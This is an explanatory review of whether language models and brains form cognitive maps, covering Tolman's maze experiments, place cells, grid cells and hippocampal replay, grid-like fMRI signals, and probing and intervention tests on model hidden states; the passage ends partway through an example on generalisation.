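# Do language models build cognitive maps that support planning and inference?

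## What a cognitive map is, and what would show that a language model has one

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or things relate to one another, which lets its owner infer relations it has never directly observed. For example, someone who has walked from home to school and, on another day, from home to the bakery can use a cognitive map to point from the school to the bakery. The American psychologist Edward Tolman named the idea in a 1948 paper, *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since applied it to people, many other animals and non-spatial knowledge, such as who is friends with whom. More recently, researchers have looked for cognitive maps in language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. It is still an open question whether a system that learned from text forms such maps, and whether any maps researchers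 find in a model affect its answers.

### Tolman's rats

Many American psychologists in the 1940s explained animal learning by links between stimuli and responses. On this view, when a rat turns left at a junction and finds food, the food strengthens its tendency to turn left there. If animals learn only in this way, a rat that never finds food in a maze should learn little about the maze, and a rat whose usual path is blocked should not know which other path to take.

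Experiments on latent learning gave evidence that animals can learn without reward. Tolman, and Blodgett before him, let rats explore a maze of T-shaped junctions with no food in it. For days the rats kept entering dead ends and showed no sign of progress. After three to eleven days, the experimenters put food in the goal box, and these rats then did markedly better than rats that had found food there from the start but had never explored. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) review this work in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. In a study by Karn and Munn, rats whose unrewarded trials always ended at the future food site later learned faster than rats that were lifted out from anywhere in the maze, and both groups beat rats that had not explored. Menezes and colleagues simulated an agent that also benefited more from exploration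 that ended at the goal. For each place, the agent stores how often it expects to be at every other place in the near future. This table, called a successor representation, contains no distances or directions. Latent learning is therefore good evidence that animals learn a layout without reward, but it doesn't show much about how they store it.

Tolman's 1948 paper made the 1946 shortcut experiment famous. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 female rats to cross a platform and follow a winding runway to food. They then blocked the runway and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform, so the apparatus became known as the sunburst maze. Path 6 led almost directly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took path 6, compared with about 8% expected by chance. No rat had run down path 6 before, so rewards could not have made it a habit. Tolman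 concluded that the rats had learned a "wider comprehensive map" of the space.

Few later experiments have reproduced the result. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 13 published studies containing 47 experiments, and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, the animals picked a path right beside the blocked one, and in 26% they had no preference. Critics have long argued that Tolman's rats could simply have run towards a lamp that his team placed behind the food. But when later experimenters moved the lamp, rats almost never followed it, and nobody has satisfactorily explained why the original rats did so well. Duvelle and Grieves think the maze is poor evidence of map use on its own, but that the wider theory survives because it rests on much other evidence, including neurons that fire when an animal is at particular places.

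Their review reports that, in a virtual version of the maze, the group of people who took the shortcut most often was no better at pointing to the goal than groups who did not take it. This matters for testing language models because a shortcut test can fail a subject who knows where the goal is or pass one who is using a simpler trick.

Tolman's definition of a cognitive map, based on his work with rats, was fairly loose. Peer, Brunec and colleagues (2021) write in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* that he thought animals form representations of their surroundings that are more than a chain of associations, and can do so without immediate reward. In 1978 the neuroscientists O'Keefe and Nadel narrowed this to a map with Euclidean geometry, while other researchers proposed networks of connected places. Behrens, Muller and colleagues (2018) stress in *What Is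 a Cognitive Map?* that Tolman meant a systematic organization of knowledge in every domain of behaviour, not only physical space. This broader sense makes it reasonable to look for a cognitive map in a language model, which has never moved through an environment.

### Routes, graphs and metric maps

Mill is 3 km north of Park, and Quay is 4 km east of Mill. A traveller has walked from Park to Mill and then to Quay. What the traveller can do next depends on the form their memory of the walk takes.

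A traveller with route memory has stored a sequence of steps, such as going up from Park to Mill, turning right and carrying on to Quay. The sequence works as long as nothing is in the way, but the traveller can't combine it with other routes. Even if they have also walked from Inn through Mill to Ferry, they can't use the two sequences to work out the way from Park to Ferry. Such knowledge becomes a map only when the traveller can infer new routes and shortcuts from old segments, according to the definition in *Metric information in cognitive maps* (2023).

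A relational graph stores the places and the links between them. Mill is now a single item with four neighbours, and the traveller finds a path from Park to Ferry by following links. If the graph also stores the lengths of the links, the traveller can add 3 km and 4 km to get a 7 km path from Park to Quay. The traveller cannot work out the straight-line distance, because nothing in the graph determines the angle between the two roads, so it could be anywhere from 1 to 7 km.

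A metric map gives every place coordinates. If Park is at (0, 0), then Mill is at (0, 3) and Quay is at (4, 3). The straight-line distance from Park to Quay is √(4² + 3²) = 5 km, on a bearing of about 53 degrees east of north. Both figures follow from the coordinates, although nobody told the traveller either one or walked that line.

*From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) describes an intermediate case, a labelled graph whose links carry rough local lengths and angles. Someone with such a graph could add the two legs as vectors when asked, and arrive at about 5 km without ever having stored a coordinate. A correct answer of 5 km therefore rules out route memory and a graph without directions, but it does not establish a metric map. A better test is whether the answers are consistent with each other. If distances are computed from coordinates, Park is as far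 from Quay as Quay is from Park, and every loop closes. A labelled graph guarantees neither, and human judgements often break both rules. Peer and colleagues cite studies in which people's estimates of a distance changed with the direction of travel, and in which people remembered corners as closer to 90 degrees than they were, which made the remembered layout impossible.

Chrastil and Warren's experiment suggests that people's knowledge of a space is roughly a labelled graph. They let 32 volunteers walk around a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes, then asked them to get from one object to another. On successful trials, the person had never walked 63% of the direct routes and 90% of the routes around a barrier, which route memory cannot explain. Yet in an earlier study in the same maze, when people tried to walk in a straight line to an object they could not see, their errors averaged around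 70 degrees, compared with 90 for pure guessing. Most people would fail a strict test for a metric map of that maze, so such a test may be too strict for a language model.

The distinction between maps and graphs also applies to things other than places. A person might remember acquaintances by where each one falls on personality scales, which is map-like, or by who is friends with whom, which is a graph.

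### Inside a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates these vectors in turn. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state at the word "Quay" can encode both the word itself and what the earlier text said about Quay.

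Information moves between tokens by a mechanism called attention. From each hidden state, the model computes a key, which works like the label on a folder, and a value, which works like the contents. When the model processes a later token, it compares a query computed from that token with the keys of earlier ones, and takes in the most information from the values whose keys match best. At the end of the stack, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern all these computations, so that the token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability, without anyone building a map into the model.

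A model can learn a layout from its training or from its prompt. What it learned about France during training is stored in its weights and is available in every conversation. Park, Mill and Quay appear only in the prompt. The weights stay fixed while the model reads, so whatever it learns about these three places is held in the hidden states, keys and values computed from the prompt. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) bases its experiments on this fact. The stated relations can affect the answer only through those stored numbers, so a researcher can change the information available to the model by changing the numbers. Evidence about one kind of learning doesn't show whether the model is capable of the other, since a model might have a decent map of Europe in its weights but fail to build a map of three villages from a prompt.

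Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes down Pythagoras's theorem and applies it will get 5 km, but the answer may come from those written steps rather than from a map.

### Finding a representation and showing that it is used

The usual tool for looking inside a language model is the linear probe. To test whether hidden states carry latitude, a researcher collects the hidden state *h* for many city names and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* comes as close as possible to each city's latitude. The researcher then tries the formula on cities left out of the fitting. If it predicts their latitudes well too, the hidden states contain latitude in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract.

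But the model itself may never compute that sum, or anything like it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a simple example of a hidden state with two parts, where one part contains the map and the later layers use only the other. A probe can decode the map, but erasing it does not change the model's output. They add that hidden states contain so many numbers that some linear formula will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses it. Information that a researcher can decode but that does not affect the answer is an inert representation, and experiments on structures learned from a prompt have found examples.

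To test whether a network uses the information in its internal states, researchers change those states and see whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when the researchers held that neuron at one and negative text when they held it at zero.

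Much of this research goes under the name of "world models", a term which, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes, lacks a precise definition. Li and colleagues offer one that starts from probing. Let *w* now stand for a state of the world, say a living room with a robot vacuum cleaner in it. Let α be the process that turns the room into the network's input (a camera), *f*₁ the first part of the network's computation, up to some hidden state, and *g* a simple function such as a linear probe. The network contains a world model if

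*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*),

where φ(*w*) is a simplified description that a person can understand, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In practice an approximate match will do.

Recoverability of this sort is the whole of the basic definition, and Li and colleagues are frank that it lets in trivial cases. They add further conditions to keep those out. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could have extracted the same description straight from the input. This is a real worry for geography, because bare counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of it. A world model is *emergent* only if the description cannot be read straight off the output, since otherwise the task itself would have forced the network to represent it. And it is *causal* if some feature of the output depends on it. Writing *z* for the hidden state, *f*₂ for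 the rest of the network and *k* for the feature of interest, such as the tone of a review, the condition is

*k*(*f*₂(*z*)) = ψ(*g*(*z*))

for some function ψ, with the proviso that the feature varies. Li and colleagues recommend checking this on hidden states that ordinary inputs never produce, which is what an intervention does. Only the causal condition speaks to use.

Even a causal world model can fall short of a cognitive map. Li and colleagues deliberately leave actions and their effects out of their definition, so a network that tracks a robot's current position would qualify as a world model even if it could not plan a route across the room. They also do not define a world model by its behaviour, and would not call a lookup table a model of tic-tac-toe even though it could predict every position perfectly. Evidence for a cognitive map has to come from both the network's behaviour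 and its internals.

### Tests for a map

The simplest test is to ask the model about a relation that neither the prompt nor its training text states, such as the straight-line distance from Park to Quay. It is hard to guarantee that the training text omits the distance between real cities such as Paris and Lyon, but much easier with invented places.

Shortcuts and detours are harder to get right by repeating learned routes. If the road from Mill to Quay closes and another route exists, a model with only route memory will keep giving the old directions. Finding the detour requires at least a graph, and finding a straight-line shortcut also requires information about direction. Given the history of the sunburst maze, it is also worth checking for simple strategies, such as picking the option closest to the familiar one.

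Suppose a model has learned a set of connections, and then learns that the bridge out of Mill now leads to Ferry instead of Quay. Every plan that crossed the bridge has to change, including plans that start far away. Researchers call this transition revaluation. A system that stores complete routes will get the distant plans wrong until it relearns them. A system that relies on a successor representation will too, because the expected visits it stores for every place leading to the bridge still reflect the old link. A system that stores individual links and plans from them only has to correct one link.

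Changing the names in a problem helps to show whether a model uses the structure of the problem or associations with particular words. A model that reads that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol may infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. If it is using the family relations, it should do as well when we replace the names with random strings of letters, as Qin and colleagues did in their experiments. If it does much worse, it was probably relying on associations with the familiar names.

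Finally, a researcher can alter the map and predict the resulting mistake. Suppose a pattern in the hidden states appears to encode Quay's position, and the researcher overwrites it with the pattern for a point 4 km south of Mill instead of 4 km east. A model that uses the pattern should now place Quay 1 km from Park, due south. Garbled answers would show only that the edit had damaged something. An unchanged answer of 5 km would suggest that the model does not use the pattern for this question, though Li and colleagues warn that a model may read and write the same information at several layers, so an edit at one layer could fail even if the model uses the information.

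## Brain recordings: how animals map physical space and plan routes

### Place cells and grid cells

Neuroscientists found the first candidate for Tolman's map in the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is essential for forming new memories. They already knew that rats with hippocampal damage do badly in mazes. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, suggested that these rats had lost the neural system that maps an animal's environment. According to The Psychologist, the two researchers looked for that system by implanting microelectrodes in the brains of 23 rats and recording single neurons while the animals moved about. Some neurons fired when the rat was in one part of the testing platform and facing a particular way.

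Neuroscientists now call these neurons place cells, and the region where a cell fires is its place field. A typical place cell fires less than once a second over most of a room, but can fire more than 100 times a second inside its field. Different cells have different fields, so together they cover the floor. Cells next to each other in the brain do not have neighbouring fields, so their arrangement does not form a picture of the room. But a researcher who records enough cells at once can work out where the rat is from which cells are firing. When the rat moves to a very different environment, the fields rearrange, as if the brain had switched to another map.

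In 2005 Hafting and colleagues reported a more regular pattern in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies most of the input to the hippocampus. They let rats roam a large enclosure and marked where each rat was every time a given neuron fired. The marks formed clusters at the corners of equilateral triangles that tiled the whole floor. In the part of the cortex they sampled, neighbouring clusters were 39 to 73 cm apart. Each of these grid cells fires in many places, so one cell alone cannot show where the rat is, but a set of cells with different spacings and offsets can.

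Many neuroscientists think that grid cells take part in path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. At each moment the brain would update its estimate as follows:

new position = old position + speed × direction × time elapsed.

Suppose a rat leaves its nest at (0, 0), runs east at 20 cm a second for two seconds, and then runs north at 10 cm a second for three seconds. At (40, 30), it is √(40² + 30²) = 50 cm from the nest and can head straight back, even though it has never run that line before. In most models of how the rat tracks its position, one group of cells holds the position estimate, and others supply the speed and direction that update it. Some entorhinal cells do fire according to which way the head is pointing. Grid patterns also persist in the dark, as expected if movement drives them. Small errors build up with every step, but landmarks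 can correct them. When experimenters rotate a cue card on the wall, the grid rotates by the same amount.

A metric map needs a rigid grid, but the triangular grid in which grid cells fire changes with the enclosure. Barry and colleagues found in 2007 that its spacing changes when experimenters resize a familiar enclosure, and later work found that lopsided enclosures distort the triangles. Distances computed from the grid would therefore depend on the enclosure's size and shape. It is also unclear how much path integration depends on grid cells, since people appear able to do it without an intact entorhinal cortex.

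### Human maps that no sheet of paper could hold

Chrastil and Warren's hedge maze had an ordinary layout, and people's knowledge of it was roughly a labelled graph. In 2017 Warren and colleagues tested the same idea in a virtual maze with a physically impossible layout. It contained two "wormholes" that seamlessly moved walkers to another part of the maze and rotated their view. No single set of coordinates fits such a maze, because an object can lie in one direction by the ordinary paths and in another through a wormhole. People learned the maze without noticing anything wrong with it. When they had to walk straight to an object, the wormholes shifted their headings far from its true direction.

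Anyone fitting every object into one coordinate system should have run into a contradiction, which a labelled graph avoids because its loops don't have to close. The experiment is strong evidence that people can find their way, and even take rough shortcuts, without a metric map.

Kryven, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, propose that people store many layouts as short programs rather than as sets of coordinates. These programs list the repeated pieces and specify where each copy goes and whether to turn or flip it. For example, a hotel corridor with twelve identical rooms is easier to remember as one room and an instruction to repeat it. A planner can then work out once how to search a piece and reuse the plan for every copy. This saves a great deal of computation but leads to a longer walk in some buildings.

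In a test of this idea, 30 people searched for a hidden exit in on-screen mazes built from repeated units. The mazes were designed so that planners that did not account for the repetition would either prefer a path that cut across the units or have no preference. In all 20 mazes analysed, people mostly finished one unit before starting the next. A computer model that planned unit by unit, using programs written by the language model GPT-4, predicted their choices better than either an optimal planner or one that looked only a short way ahead.

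The experiment is better evidence of how people search than of how they store a map. The models Kryven and colleagues compared all assume that the walls are known and only the exit is hidden, so the task did not depend much on remembering a layout. Someone who searched all of the nearest area before moving on would also have looked modular, even if they hadn't noticed that the areas were copies.

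### Damage to the hippocampus

Recordings alone do not show that the firing of place cells helps an animal find its way. The crudest test is to damage the hippocampus and see what the animal can no longer do. In 1982, Morris and colleagues trained rats to find a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool of cloudy water. Each rat started from different points around the edge, so it could not rely on a fixed sequence of turns and had to use what it could see around the room. Rats with hippocampal lesions had great difficulty finding the platform. They could still swim to a visible one, so weak swimming or a lack of interest in getting out does not explain their difficulty.

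Removing the part of the entorhinal cortex that contains grid cells has a milder effect. When Hales and colleagues (2014) did this in rats, place cells still fired in particular places, but over areas nearly twice as broad, and the rats had trouble learning a rearranged water maze.

Lesions stop everything the hippocampus does, including place-cell firing, so they cannot show which activity mattered. Some flexible navigation also survives them. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals could still take new routes to a goal that stayed in one place. The hippocampus seems to matter most when the goal or the layout has recently changed.

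### Replay that runs ahead

Place cells also fire when the animal is away from the locations they represent. When a rat stops to eat or rest, the cells for a path that takes several seconds to run often fire in order within about a tenth of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay, and it mostly happens during sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus. A rat might use replay to consult its map before it sets off.

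Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for this in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. On every trial, a rat first had to search for chocolate in an unpredictable well, then could get more from a Home well, whose location changed each day. Four rats learned the task and took shorter paths to Home than to the unpredictable wells. The electrodes recorded up to 250 place cells at once, enough to decode the path each replay depicted.

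Replays that began away from Home ended there more often than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the path it had just taken. The match with the upcoming path held even in the first 19 trials of each day, when the rat never set out for Home from the same well twice, so the hippocampus was not just repeating a route the rat had already run. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than Home, the replays followed that path and depicted Home less.

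Finding a route across an open floor is fairly easy, since almost any line from the rat to the goal is usable. In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, Widloski and Foster (2022) made the problem harder by putting six see-through barriers into a smaller arena with nine wells. The barriers could go in any six of twelve slots, which gives 924 layouts, and every session used a new one. For each session, they scored how well the replays ran alongside the barriers rather than across them, then scored the same replays against the other 923 layouts. In 27 of 31 sessions, the real layout scored higher than at least 95% of the alternatives. The replays adapted early in the session, even in rats that had already seen dozens of conflicting layouts.

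The place fields changed much less. Between sessions, the pattern was stable in 58% of single-cell comparisons and 87% of comparisons of the whole population at a given spot. Widloski and Foster suggest that the brain keeps its representation of positions fixed and stores the barriers in the connections between place cells. This resembles a relational graph in which barriers are missing links. When a simulated network kept some of the old connections, a few of its replays ran straight through the new barrier, as did a few of the rats' replays. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) reports a similar result for goals, which quickly appear in ripples once learned, without extra place fields gathering around them.

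Most of the learning showed up in the order in which cells fired, which matters for anyone studying language models. A researcher who had recorded only where each cell fired would have seen little sign that the rats knew about the barriers.

### Planning or storage

A replay may resemble the next journey without influencing it. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, designed a task to distinguish resemblance from influence. Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which held a large reward at any time. After a rat collected that reward between 4 and 15 times, the reward moved to another arm without warning. Before every choice, the rat had to wait in the central area, which gave replay plenty of time to occur.

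While searching for the new goal, the rats did not mostly replay the arm they were about to choose, as they should have if replay were a plan. Two of the four rats replayed that arm slightly more often than chance, and the other two no more often than chance. The rats replayed the arm that had held the previous reward much more often. It accounted for about 20% of the replays of places outside the central area, against 12.5% if all eight arms were equally likely, and it stayed over-represented long after the rats had gone back to visiting it no more than other arms. Replaying it did not change how likely a rat was to go there. Rats replayed the correct arm no less often before mistakes than before correct choices, and a statistical model could barely predict mistakes from the replay counts. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories, especially of places where the animal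 has found rewards and places it has not visited for a while.

They also found that replay of the current goal became more common as rewards accumulated there. Home was the only well in the earlier arena that repeatedly gave rewards, so its reward history might explain why so many replays ended there, but not why replays also followed the rat's path when it was heading elsewhere. The tasks also differed in that the rats needed new routes in the arena, whereas in the eight-arm maze they were well trained and only had to remember which arm to enter, since the way into each was obvious. Replay might help to construct a route but contribute little to a choice between familiar ones, though neither experiment tested both.

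*The time course and organization of hippocampal replay* (Mallory, Widloski and Foster, 2025) reports that after a rat stops moving, its replays avoid the path it has just taken. This weakens one part of the case that replays are used for planning, because it would make replays resemble the animal's future path more than its past path even if the animal were not planning, though it would not by itself make them end at the goal.

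Interrupting replay is a more direct test of its function than watching it. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, trained rats on a W-shaped track, where food appeared if they visited the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right. Returning to the centre is simple, but going out again is harder because the rat has to remember which side it visited last and choose the other. In six rats, a computer detected each ripple and triggered an electrical pulse that ended it within 25 milliseconds. Four control rats got the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, and another four got none.

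Over eight days, all six rats with interrupted ripples learned the outward rule more slowly than all eight controls. They learned to return to the centre at the normal rate. Their place fields were as stable as those of rats with delayed pulses, with correlations between sessions of 0.80 and 0.81. The rats with interrupted ripples therefore did worse at a task that depends on the hippocampus even though their place cells appeared normal, so decoding their position would not have revealed the problem.

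The deficit could reflect poor planning on each trial or poor learning across days. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, tried to separate these by testing rats that already knew the rules and had to remember only new locations. In one task, five rats visited four arms of an eight-arm maze and, after a gap of several seconds, had to find the other four. They completed 68% of trials without a mistake when their ripples were interrupted, 73% with delayed pulses and 72% with no pulses, but the differences were not significant. In another task, rats learned which four arms held food that day in about 11 trials with interruption and about 9 without, also not a significant difference. A third task gave the same result. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suspect that waking replay works slowly, over hours or longer.

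Studies of rest and sleep fit that view. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) found that rats did worse on a spatial task when experimenters eliminated ripples in the period after training, and *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010) reported a similar deficit. However, when Jadhav and colleagues began interrupting ripples in three of their control rats after eight days of training on the W-shaped track, performance fell within two days, which is rather fast for a process that only stores memories. Even so, there is currently stronger evidence that replay helps to store and update the map than that it picks the next move.

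The experiment on the W-shaped track came 41 years after the discovery of place cells, and it still cut off replays without regard to where they led. To show that a particular replay sends a rat to a particular well, an experimenter would have to change the destination in the replay and see whether the rat goes to the new one. Overwriting Quay's position in a language model is the same kind of test, but it is much easier to do, because a researcher with the model's weights can read and change every number in a hidden state, whereas even the best of these recordings picked up only a few hundred cells.

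## Brain recordings: maps of concepts, social relations and hidden rules

Tolman meant his cognitive map to cover all kinds of knowledge, so neuroscientists have asked whether the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex also map things without a location, such as the shapes of birds or the social rank of strangers.

### Birds as points on a plane

In 2016 Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens treated pictures of birds as points on a plane, with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other. A bird that changed shape moved across this plane in a direction that depended on how fast its legs grew compared with its neck. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the procedure. People watched birds morph and learned that certain shapes went with certain Christmas symbols. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw a bird morph for one second, imagined it changing in the same way for four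 more, and chose the symbol it would have reached.

The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across large groups of neurons and cannot pick out a single grid cell. Researchers instead look for a pattern in the summed activity of many grid cells, which might rise and fall with the direction of travel, repeating every 60 degrees. This pattern could arise because a triangular grid looks the same after a 60-degree turn and neighbouring grid cells share an orientation.

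To find this six-fold signal, researchers take the direction θ of each imagined journey and fit the curve

signal = *a* cos 6θ + *b* sin 6θ + a constant.

The fitted weights *a* and *b* determine the grid angle φ, the direction at which the signal peaks. Even pure noise yields a grid angle, so researchers estimate φ from one part of the data and check whether the signal in another part follows cos 6(θ − φ). If φ is 10 degrees, the signal should peak at 10, 70 and 130 degrees and so on, and dip halfway between. A bird whose legs grow about 2.7 times as fast as its neck changes in the 70-degree direction, so it should produce a strong signal. If its legs and neck grow equally fast, the direction is 45 degrees and the signal should be weak, because there is a dip at 40 degrees.

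The 2016 experiment found the six-fold signal in much the same regions as earlier studies of people moving through virtual spaces. In *Grid angle consistency between separate sessions acquired within the same day*, Constantinescu (2016) took the grid angle of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, from one session and tested it on another less than half an hour later. The angle was consistent between these sessions, and also between sessions more than a week apart.

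A relational graph has no directions, so it should not produce a signal that repeats every 60 degrees. The result suggests that the brain represented the birds with something like coordinates. However, the experimenters had built the two axes into the task and let people watch the birds move smoothly along them. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, a critical review, points out that all such tasks use very few features, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to less constrained thinking.

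### Sounds and social rank

Aronov and colleagues (2017) recorded single neurons in rats that controlled the pitch of a tone instead of moving through a room. A rat held down a lever to make the tone rise from 2 to 22 kHz, and earned a reward if it let go between 15 and 22 kHz. The tone rose at a different speed on each trial, so a neuron that only tracked time would not fire at a consistent pitch. According to *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, 5.5% of the cells recorded in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and 9.4% of those in the medial entorhinal cortex fired at a particular pitch. Most of these cells stopped responding when the rat heard the same rising tone without controlling it, so they were not simply detecting sounds.

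Many of these neurons also behaved as place or grid cells when the rat explored a floor, which suggests that the same cells can serve both purposes. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* offers a more mundane explanation, that pitch maps naturally onto space because people associate higher notes with higher places. The review that gives the percentages also finds that hippocampal cells appear to respond to simple sounds when experimenters don't account for the animal's location, as Aronov's team did not. If the rats shifted position as the tone rose, some of the apparent pitch cells might have been responding to location instead.

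Park, Miller and Boorman (2021) tested whether people would build a two-dimensional map that nobody had shown them. Participants learned how 16 strangers ranked in competence and popularity by comparing pairs on one trait at a time. In the scanner, they then judged which of two strangers would make the better business partner for a third, which required combining the two traits. The entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex showed a six-fold signal for the direction of the straight line between two people on the plane of competence and popularity. Participants had never seen that plane or moved along the line. This resembles inferring the direct line from Park to Quay after learning the two roads separately, and is better evidence of a map than the bird experiment.

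Many relations, such as friendships, do not fit on a plane. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026) build on their earlier finding that people can transfer knowledge between tasks that share only the statistical rules for moving from one state to the next. They propose that the entorhinal cortex represents this shared structure. If so, grids would be only one form the representation can take.

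### Does the grid-like signal guide behaviour?

Other groups have since reported similar signals. *The hearing hippocampus* lists studies of smells and written words, and notes that most of this evidence is indirect. In a 2026 experiment, people adjusted unfamiliar objects to match a prototype without knowing that the starting shapes formed a ring around it. *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* reports a six-fold signal in the participants' entorhinal cortex and a three-fold signal in their hippocampus. Their performance also rose and fell three times around the ring, in step with the hippocampal signal.

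The effects can be fragile. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024) estimated grid angles in several brain regions of 38 people, but only two, from the right frontal pole and the right entorhinal cortex, predicted activity elsewhere. It also reports some clusters at a looser statistical threshold than others. Having so many regions and thresholds to choose from makes a positive result by chance more likely. The study of vowel sounds found no six-fold pattern in brain activity as people listened to one vowel changing into another.

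A brain signal can also be real and have little to do with what people decide. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (Yu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 48 people. Participants moved coloured shields around a circular planet to block missiles, and learned that each colour had its own target location. Occasionally, all the targets rotated together by 90 degrees without warning. Someone who knew the targets' relative positions could see where one had moved and work out the rest. People did this well with familiar colours, and their errors fell sharply after a single surprise. With colours they had practised in only one of the two arrangements, 10 of the 48 clearly did better than guessing.

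If the brain uses a grid to carry knowledge from one arrangement to the other, the grid should turn with the targets. Since the pattern repeats every 60 degrees, a turn of 90 degrees has the same effect as a turn of 30, which puts the new peaks where the old dips were. Yu and colleagues found this reversal in the right posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. In 73% of participants, the grid angles for the two arrangements were more than 15 degrees apart.

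But the grid turned too slowly to explain how quickly people adapted. Their improvement was more closely related to other signals in frontal and parietal regions, which represented which target was relevant and where it was. The one grid-like code Yu and colleagues could measure was therefore probably not what let people adapt. They found no six-fold signal in the entorhinal cortex, even at a very lenient threshold, but fMRI may have missed it, so the entorhinal grid could still have played a part.

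Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, found a similar split. People followed changes in emotion through morphing faces and through sequences of phrases. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed a six-fold signal that carried over from faces to phrases but was independent of people's behaviour. Other signals in the same region tracked the distance between emotions and predicted people's judgements from trial to trial.

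Recordings from single neurons would settle some of these doubts. The 2022 critical review recommended making such recordings in human patients, because blood oxygen measures neural firing only indirectly. Yu and colleagues cite newer work in rodents and monkeys in which entorhinal neurons tiled task spaces defined by landmarks or sounds. This work makes it more plausible that grid cells produce at least some of the human signals, but it doesn't show which ones.

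### Learning what cannot be seen

Neck length and pitch can be seen or heard, but an animal may also need to know something its senses do not currently reveal, such as which of two similar places it is in. Sun and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of neurons in the hippocampus of mice as they learned to collect water in two virtual corridors that differed only slightly. Activity in the two corridors was very similar at first, but it separated as the mice learned, until places that looked alike but belonged to different corridors had distinct activity patterns. A statistical model with explicit hidden states reproduced much of this change. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did not naturally develop the same separation when trained on the task.

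Giving each hidden state its own pattern prevents mix-ups, but it does not by itself help an animal apply what it learned in one state to another. The patterns also need to be related in a systematic way. The best evidence that this happens in people comes from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (*Nature*, 2024) reports the study, and Courellis (2025) gives a longer account in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*.

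Seventeen patients saw four pictures, one at a time: a person, a macaque, a piece of fruit and a car. They pressed left or right for each, and a correct answer earned them 5 or 25 cents. At first, left might be correct for the person and the fruit, and right for the macaque and the car. After 15 to 32 trials, all four correct answers switched without warning, and later they switched back. Zeng and Wang have since given the same kind of task to language models.

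Patients are bound to get the first answer after a reversal wrong. A patient who learns each picture separately will also get the next one wrong and have to relearn all four. A patient who has understood the hidden rule, or context, can infer from one mistake that every answer has changed. The team therefore looked at the first new picture after that mistake. Patients answered it correctly more often than chance in 22 of the 36 usable sessions. In the other 14, they still did well by the end of each block, so they had learned the answers but were not inferring the reversal.

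### Four points and a parallelogram

Courellis's team wanted to know whether neurons represented the context in a form that would carry over from one picture to another. Take two neurons and two pictures, A and B, and write the neurons' firing rates, in spikes per second, as a pair of numbers:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | (2, 2) | (2, 6) |
| Picture B | (6, 3) | (6, 7) |

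These four points form a parallelogram. Changing the context adds (0, 4) for either picture, and changing the picture from A to B adds (4, 1) in either context.

The first measure is cross-condition generalisation performance. A researcher trains a linear probe to tell the contexts apart using picture A alone, then tests it on picture B. The probe learns that the context is 2 when the second neuron fires more than four times a second. This rule also works for picture B, where the second neuron fires 3 times a second in one context and 7 in the other, so the probe scores 100%.

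If picture B in context 2 gave (10, 3) instead of (6, 7), a probe trained on picture B could still separate the two contexts perfectly, using the first neuron. But the rule learned from picture A would put both of B's points in context 1 and score 50%, no better than guessing. The neurons would still encode the context, but differently for each picture.

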